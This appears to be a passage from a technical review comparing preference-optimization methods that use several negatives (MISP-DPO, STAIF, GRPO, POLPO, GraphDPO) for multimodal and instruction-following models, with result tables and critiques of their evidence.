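Li and colleagues trained three models on about 5,000 examples from RLHF-V, a set of images with preferred and dispreferred answers. Each cell gives the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, where lower is better, then accuracy on HallusionBench, another test of whether answers match the image:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
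|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0 / 47.7 | 18.1 / 70.5 | 22.3 / 64.7 |
| DPO, text pairs only | 37.5 / 55.6 | 11.5 / 69.9 | 18.8 / 65.2 |
| mDPO, one negative image | 49.8 / 47.3 | 14.9 / 67.4 | 21.3 / 62.9 |
| CHiP, one negative image | 34.0 / 52.0 | 13.8 / 66.1 | 16.0 / 62.1 |
| Three random images | 36.5 / 55.9 | 16.7 / 70.2 | 16.7 / 65.0 |
| Three selected images | 32.3 / 57.5 | 11.5 / 71.2 | 13.5 / 65.5 |

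The selected images beat the random ones in all six comparisons, but the margins are modest. The hallucination rates in those two rows match whole numbers of answers out of 96, so the differences are four, five and three answers. On HallusionBench, adding random images to text-only DPO barely changed the result, so adding several negatives was not enough to produce a clear gain.

The comparison with mDPO and CHiP is weaker evidence about the number of negatives, because these methods also use different images and training settings. A reviewer suggested testing every selection method with a single negative, but Li and colleagues declined because they had designed theirs for three. They did vary the number of selected images and found that one or two were too few, three worked best, and five lowered the HallusionBench score.

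They also replaced the joint form with a simple average of losses, which gave a HallusionBench accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 65.5% for the full method. Replacing the selected images with random ones gave 65.0%, so the form of the loss mattered slightly more here than the choice of images. Neither difference is large, and the experiment does not include repeated runs.

It is also unclear whether random or selected images work better for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MMVP, a test of fine visual details. The paper reports that the model scored 74.25% with random images and 72.00% with selected ones, but the table for the reviewers swaps the two numbers.

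### Difficulty and diversity

Self-Contrast discards the responses most similar to the reference answer, and MISP-DPO favors images that differ strongly from the correct one. Neither method deliberately looks for hard negatives, if that means candidates that score close to the preferred one. Li and colleagues call their images hard negatives, but they mean that the difference from the correct image is hard for the autoencoder to reconstruct. They don't use the scores of the model being trained to select the images.

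Li and colleagues also tested the three images most similar to the correct one. The hallucination rate was 19.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, worse than with random images, and 12.5% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, better than with random images but slightly worse than with selected ones. They say that similar images do not provide challenging enough guidance. False negatives are another possible explanation, because the description of the egg on a blue plate may also be true of a very similar photo. MISP-DPO does not check for this, though choosing images with large differences probably reduces the risk.

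Recommendation has the same problem, since items that users ignored may be false negatives. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* reports better rankings when negatives are drawn at random from a pool of highly ranked items than when fixed hard negatives are used. Random draws may help by not repeatedly pushing down the same false negative.

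Diversity matters for the theorem as well. Suppose the gradients of any two negatives have a correlation of 0.2. Sixteen negatives would reduce the variance of the negatives' part of the gradient only to 0.2 + 0.8/16 = 0.25 of its original value, as much as four independent negatives would. With λ = 0.8 and ρ = 0, those sixteen could replace 2.5 pairs, while sixteen independent negatives could replace four. Self-Contrast removes identical responses but does nothing else to make the negatives differ, so its samples might include eight versions of the three-minute advice.

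Li and colleagues likewise attribute the decline beyond three images to redundancy, since later images mostly repeat differences the first ones cover. The reviewer who asked about the decline had pointed out that the diversity bonus should prevent such redundancy. The joint form could also make redundancy more harmful, as with duplicate negatives in S-DPO.

For text, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) combine both considerations in *AMPO*. The model generates many responses, and AMPO keeps a small subset that covers very high and very low rewards as well as different meanings. Unlike Self-Contrast, AMPO requires reward scores.

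### The cost of finding negatives

Self-Contrast has to generate its negatives. The model writes 64 responses to each of 18,000 prompts, about 1.15 million in total, and at most 288,000 of them become negatives. DPO then trains on sixteen times as many pairs as it would with one negative per prompt. Liu and colleagues consider this cheap compared with collecting preferences, but they do not report computing times.

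MISP-DPO uses existing photos, so selection takes much less compute. Computing the embeddings, training the autoencoder and choosing the images took 33 minutes in total on one A100 GPU. Training the model then took about 3.6 seconds per example, compared with 3.1 for mDPO and 2.6 for DPO on text alone. Using many more images could make training slow, because the model has to process the answer again with each image.

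## Judging responses on several requirements at once

An instruction with several requirements is a natural source of varied negatives, because a response can break any one of them. Take the instruction "Explain how to hard-boil an egg as a numbered list, in at most 15 words and in an encouraging tone":

| Response | List | Length | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boil it for ten minutes. 2. Cool it. You'll do great! | yes | yes | yes |
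| Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it. You'll do great! | no | yes | yes |
| 1. Boil it for ten minutes. 2. Cool it in a bowl of cold water. You're going to do great! | yes | no | yes |
| 1. Boil it for ten minutes. 2. Cool it. | yes | yes | no |

The first response is the best, and each of the other three has a different fault. Training could use those three as negatives in the joint form. It could also use the individual checks, which are still informative when no response meets every requirement.

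### Deliberately flawed responses in STAIF

*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, from hard constraints, such as a word limit, which a program can check. Training first uses preference optimization with several negatives to teach the soft constraints, then reinforcement learning to teach the hard ones.

The negatives for each instruction are a large language model's answers to three altered versions of it. One version drops half of the soft constraints, another drops all of them, and the third reverses them, for example by asking for a casual tone instead of a formal one. The dataset has 31,088 instructions in Chinese and English, with an average of 7.8 constraints each.

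These negatives mostly get worse from the first to the third, whereas the egg responses each break a different requirement. Some of these negatives may also be false, because a model can satisfy a constraint even after it is dropped from the prompt. For example, it may write in an encouraging tone without being asked.

The loss is S-DPO with three negatives and a β of 0.1. It treats the negatives as unordered, although an answer written with half of the soft constraints is probably better than one written with all of them reversed.

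### One flawed response or three

Hong and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Tulu3-8B-SFT. The table gives the percentage of instructions for which a model met every constraint. IFEval and IFBench check hard constraints with programs, while CFBench uses GPT-4.1 as a judge.

| Training | Qwen: IFEval | IFBench | CFBench | Tulu: IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
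| None | 69.4 | 24.4 | 44 | 68.3 | 22.1 | 29 |
| Maximum likelihood | 75.8 | 29.2 | 44 | 77.4 | 28.6 | 33 |
| Stage 1, one negative | 76.3 | 34.0 | 43 | 76.5 | 31.6 | 30 |
| Stage 1, three negatives | 79.4 | 38.4 | 46 | 80.1 | 35.0 | 33 |
| Both stages, one negative | 85.0 | 42.2 | 46 | 87.5 | 48.3 | 33 |
| Both stages, three negatives | 87.0 | 44.2 | 51 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 35 |

Three negatives beat one in every comparison. On IFEval, Stage 1 with one negative did about as well as maximum likelihood, so nearly all of Stage 1's advantage over maximum likelihood came with the other two negatives.

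The margins are small. The IFBench scores for the two stages match whole numbers of prompts out of 294, so the gain after both stages is six prompts for each model. Each score comes from a single run, and Hong and colleagues also used IFEval to choose when to stop training. They do not say which of the three flawed answers served as the single negative. If it was the one that drops only half of the soft constraints, the gain may come from adding answers with clearer faults rather than from having more negatives.

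Surprisingly, training on soft constraints helped with hard ones. This may be because Hong and colleagues checked the preferred responses against the hard constraints but describe no such check for the negatives. If the negatives weren't checked, the preferred responses would tend to be better on both kinds of constraint.

The extra negatives may also explain a gain that Hong and colleagues credit to separating the two kinds of constraint. When they ran DPO and then reinforcement learning on all constraints together, Qwen scored 84.5 on IFEval and 41.1 on IFBench. STAIF beats these scores by 2.5 and 3.1 points with three negatives, but by only 0.5 and 1.1 points with one.

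### The mutual-information explanation

Hong and colleagues point out that their loss has the same form as InfoNCE, and argue that more negatives help by tightening InfoNCE's bound on mutual information. But the bound does not apply here, because it requires independently drawn negatives, and STAIF's negatives are answers to altered versions of the same instruction.

A response usually reveals which instruction it answers, so with 31,088 instructions, the mutual information between instructions and responses could be close to log 31,088 = 10.3. The contrastive loss's estimate of it cannot exceed log 2 = 0.69 with one negative or log 4 = 1.39 with three, both far below 10.3.

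In the table, the two extra negatives add an average of about 3 points on both IFEval and IFBench, although Hong and colleagues also expect the benefit to be larger on IFBench, whose constraints differ more from those in training. A simpler explanation for the gains is that the model learns more about what the soft constraints mean from three answers with different faults.

### How GRPO weights a group

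STAIF's second stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each update has four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of responses to a prompt.
2. A program gives each response a reward r. In STAIF, this is the share of hard constraints that the response satisfies.
3. The method standardizes the rewards within the group: A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
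4. Training raises the log-probability of responses with a positive A_i and lowers that of responses with a negative one, in proportion to A_i.

The model then generates new responses for the next update. Clipping limits how far one batch can change a probability, and the original version also penalizes moving away from the reference model.

S-DPO and the first stage of STAIF train on stored responses, which may contain mistakes that the model would never make. GRPO's negatives are the model's current mistakes, so a mistake drops out of the training data once the model stops making it.

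The next table compares GRPO's weights with S-DPO's for one correct response and three wrong ones. The scores are the implicit rewards, and under GRPO the correct response has a reward of 1 and the others 0. The two columns have different scales, so only the proportions within each column matter.

| Response | Score | Push from S-DPO | Push from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | +0.53 | +1.73 |
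| Wrong | 1.5 | −0.29 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | −0.17 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | −0.06 | −0.58 |

If all four scores were equal, both methods would push down the three wrong responses equally. As the scores move apart, S-DPO pushes hardest on the wrong responses that still score high, while GRPO keeps pushing all three equally because its weights depend only on the rewards.

Standardizing also discards the size of the reward gaps. In the egg example, the complete response meets three requirements and the others meet two each, so their rewards are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Standardizing gives these responses the same weights as if their rewards were 1, 0, 0 and 0. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) point out in *Rewarding the Unlikely* that the responses give no gradient when all their rewards are equal.

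When He and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to write mathematical proofs that a program could verify, correct proofs that were already likely tended to gain probability, while the rarest almost never did. The trained model was more likely than the original to succeed within a few attempts, but less likely to succeed within hundreds. GRPO's formula gives equal weight to all correct proofs in a group, so He and colleagues suspect that the optimizer causes the bias toward likely proofs.

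Their remedy gives a lower reward to the more probable correct proofs. With this change and a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model solved 8,023 of 9,600 problems during training, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 without training.

### Whether GRPO is a contrastive method

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO works because it is implicitly contrastive. Large groups are usually thought to help by giving an accurate estimate of the average reward, but Wu and colleagues reported that groups of two responses performed on par with groups of sixteen, using one-eighth as many responses and over 70% less training time.

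The algebra behind the argument is short. If a group of K responses has m correct ones and n wrong ones, each correct response gets a weight of √(n/m) and each wrong one −√(m/n). Averaging over the group gives

gradient = (√(mn) / K) × (average over correct responses − average over wrong responses)

where the averages are of the gradients of the log-probabilities. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) writes the same objective as a sum over every pair of a correct and a wrong response. For one such pair, DPO's gradient is also a positive weight times the difference between the two responses' gradients. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the two methods are equivalent up to this weighting, provided that the rewards are 0 or 1 and clipping plays no part.

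The equivalence is real but weaker than it sounds, because it comes from subtracting the mean reward, which reinforcement-learning methods did long before GRPO. Without the division by the standard deviation, the factor in front would be mn/K² instead of √(mn)/K, and the rest would stay the same. An important difference is that DPO's weight shrinks as the preferred response's implicit reward rises further above the rejected one's, while GRPO's depends only on how many responses are correct. GRPO also has no softmax over the candidates, so the argument does not make it a case of Sohn's joint form.

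Small groups are less useful on difficult prompts. If the model answers correctly 2% of the time, a pair contains one correct and one wrong response in only 4% of cases, while a group of sixteen contains both kinds in 28%. The average push on a prompt is also smaller with pairs, especially when the prompt is hard. By the formula above, the push with groups of sixteen is 1.9 times as large as with pairs when the success rate is 50%, and 3.6 times as large when it is 2%. Training on pairs therefore gives relatively less weight to the hardest prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends pairs mainly for success rates between 30% and 70%, and larger groups for hard problems.

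The result on pairs suggests that a single negative per update can be enough. Because the negative changes each time, the model still learns from many different mistakes over thousands of updates.

### A partial order from several checks

A reward equal to the share of requirements met can compare responses that have little in common. Suppose the model answers the egg instruction with three imperfect responses:

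- A short, curt list, which meets the first two requirements.
- A long, encouraging paragraph, which meets only the third.
- A long, curt list, which meets only the first.

If we rank the responses by the share of requirements they meet, the short list comes first and the other two tie. But nothing in the instruction implies that a list and a word limit together matter more than tone.

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, rank one response above another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more, a relation known as Pareto dominance. The short list ranks above the long list, but the paragraph is not ranked against either, so the responses are only partially ordered.

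Their method, POLPO, computes the probability of a partial order with the Plackett-Luce model, using DPO's implicit rewards as scores. It adds up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that fit. Suppose exp(s) is 3 for the short list, 2 for the paragraph and 1 for the long list. Three rankings put the short list above the long one:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Short list, paragraph, long list | 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
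| Short list, long list, paragraph | 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Paragraph, short list, long list | 2/6 × 3/4 = 1/4 |

The total is 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for the two lists alone, because the paragraph's score cancels out. The loss is −ln(3/4) ≈ 0.29, which is the ordinary DPO loss on the one settled pair.

The result differs from DPO when comparisons share a response. Suppose one response meets every requirement and two others each break a different one. Two rankings are consistent with this, both with the complete response first, so the loss is the S-DPO loss with two negatives. If all scores are equal, the two rankings have a total probability of 1/3. Treating the two comparisons as independent would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is too low because a response that ranks above one of the others is more likely to rank above the second. The pushes on the three scores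 are +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, whereas two separate DPO pairs would give +1, −1/2 and −1/2.

Eight responses can be ranked in 40,320 ways, but POLPO doesn't need to list every ranking. Rankings with the same responses left to place share the rest of the calculation, so POLPO considers at most 256 subsets of the responses. In the coding experiments, this calculation added less than 0.1% to the training time compared with GRPO.

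Like GRPO, POLPO trains on fresh groups of responses. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, programs check them, and POLPO builds a partial order and updates the model before sampling again. The reference model stays fixed throughout. If no response in a group dominates another, the group contributes nothing. The three flawed responses at the start of this section would form such a group without the complete one, since each passes a check that the others fail.

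### Pareto rankings compared with GRPO

Yamashita and colleagues first used a toy problem to show how counting passed checks can mislead. A small model had to write a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the number itself otherwise. Each number from 1 to 60 was a separate check, and only one of them, 33, is a multiple of both.

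After 153,600 sampled programs, GRPO with the share of passed checks as the reward reached an average of 98% of checks passed, but the chance of getting 33 right was 0.03%. With POLPO, that chance was 99%. Across three versions of the problem, POLPO needed about 100,000 programs to reach a 90% chance of a fully correct one. GRPO with the share as its reward reached that level within 512,000 programs in seven of fifteen runs, and GRPO with a reward only for full success never did.

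A more realistic test used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. It separates the information that training uses from the way the loss weights the responses. Each cell gives the percentage of problems fully solved by Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, averaged over three runs:

| Information from the tests | GRPO | Plackett-Luce probability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a program passes all tests | 41.5 / 66.5 | 39.9 / 66.4 |
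| Share of tests passed | 42.5 / 66.6 | 42.0 / 67.4 |
| Pareto order | 40.5 / 66.2 | 44.7 / 67.9 |

In the first two rows, where both methods had the same information, the Plackett-Luce probability had no clear advantage over GRPO. The Pareto order helped only when combined with the Plackett-Luce probability. GRPO with the Pareto order used the weights that POLPO would assign if all scores were equal, so the gap in the last row suggests that letting the weights change with the scores helps. But GRPO also clips its updates and averages over tokens, which may explain part of the gap. For the larger model, the differences are small. POLPO scored 0.5 points higher than the version that uses the share of tests passed, and that version's standard deviation across runs is 2.1.

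The remaining results mostly favor POLPO. In a single run on a set of introductory programming problems from APPS, it solved 25.9%, compared with 24.3% for the best baseline. On IFM5, which has up to five constraints per prompt, it met every constraint 61.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% for GRPO with the share of checks passed as the reward.

However, ordinary DPO on all pairs from the same Pareto order reached 61.0% on IFM5, so the pairwise form achieves almost all of the improvement over GRPO there. On MBPP, the pairwise form solved only 39.7% with the smaller model, five points below POLPO. POLPO's lead was also larger than on IFM5 in two other tests of following constraints. On MulDimIF, it met every constraint 90.1% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the pairwise form. On MathIF, which adds constraints to mathematics problems, POLPO scored 78.1% and the pairwise form 72.6% when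 the model reasoned before answering. The benefit of treating the comparisons jointly therefore varied by task.

### Preference graphs

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) represents the comparisons as a graph, with an arrow from each response to every response it beats. Its method, GraphDPO, sorts responses into levels, such as correct and incorrect, and draws arrows only from higher levels to lower ones.

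This design avoids contradictory pairs in two ways. First, arrows that only point down can never form a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Second, GraphDPO does not compare equally good responses with each other. A method that needs a strict ranking has to order them arbitrarily, so it may favor one correct solution in one group and a nearly identical one in the next. GraphDPO does not resolve contradictions in the judgments themselves. If human raters' preferences formed a loop, someone would have to decide on the levels before training. Liu and colleagues tested only levels based on automatic checks.

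For each response that beats at least one other, the loss is

L_i = −log(exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + sum over the responses it beats of exp(s_j)))

and the total loss is the average of these terms. With one correct response, it is the S-DPO loss. With several, each correct response has its own softmax against the wrong ones, so correct responses don't compete as they do in Mult-DPO. Suppose exp(s) is 4 and 1 for two correct responses and 1 for a wrong one. Mult-DPO would lower the first correct response, whereas GraphDPO raises the two by 0.10 and 0.25 and lowers the wrong one by 0.35.

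GraphDPO's levels represent separate requirements less faithfully than POLPO's partial order does. For programming problems, GraphDPO sorts programs by the share of tests they pass, so a program that passes two tests ranks above one that passes only a different test. Putting such programs on the same level wouldn't solve the problem. In the egg example, the paragraph would have to share a level with both lists, which would erase the short list's verified advantage over the long one.

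Liu and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on fresh groups of eight responses. The figures are accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS):

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO, best and worst response | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
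| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

PRO must rank all eight responses even when they are simply correct or incorrect, so it has to put equally correct responses in an arbitrary order. Its lower scores are consistent with the argument against such orders. But the comparison does not include DPO trained on every pair of a correct and an incorrect response, which would also avoid arbitrary orders.

Yamashita and colleagues ran GraphDPO on their own tasks, using the Pareto order for the arrows, and got mixed results. On IFM5, it met every constraint 59.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% for GRPO. On APPS, it solved 21.8% of the problems, compared with 23.6% for GRPO with a reward for full success. The APPS model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so this does not refute the original result. But GraphDPO also had no advantage with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP, where it solved 65.9%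 of the problems, compared with 66.5% for GRPO with the same reward.

Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the group on GSM8K. A second version of GraphDPO adds a verified correct solution to every group:

| Responses per group | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | 88.8 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 92.4 |
| With a verified solution | 91.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.8 |

Most of the benefit of larger groups came from going from two responses to four. Two responses are often both correct or both wrong, in which case the group provides no comparison. Adding a verified solution to the pairs gained 3.0 points, nearly as much as sampling two more responses. Larger groups may therefore have helped mainly because they were more likely to contain both a correct and an incorrect response.
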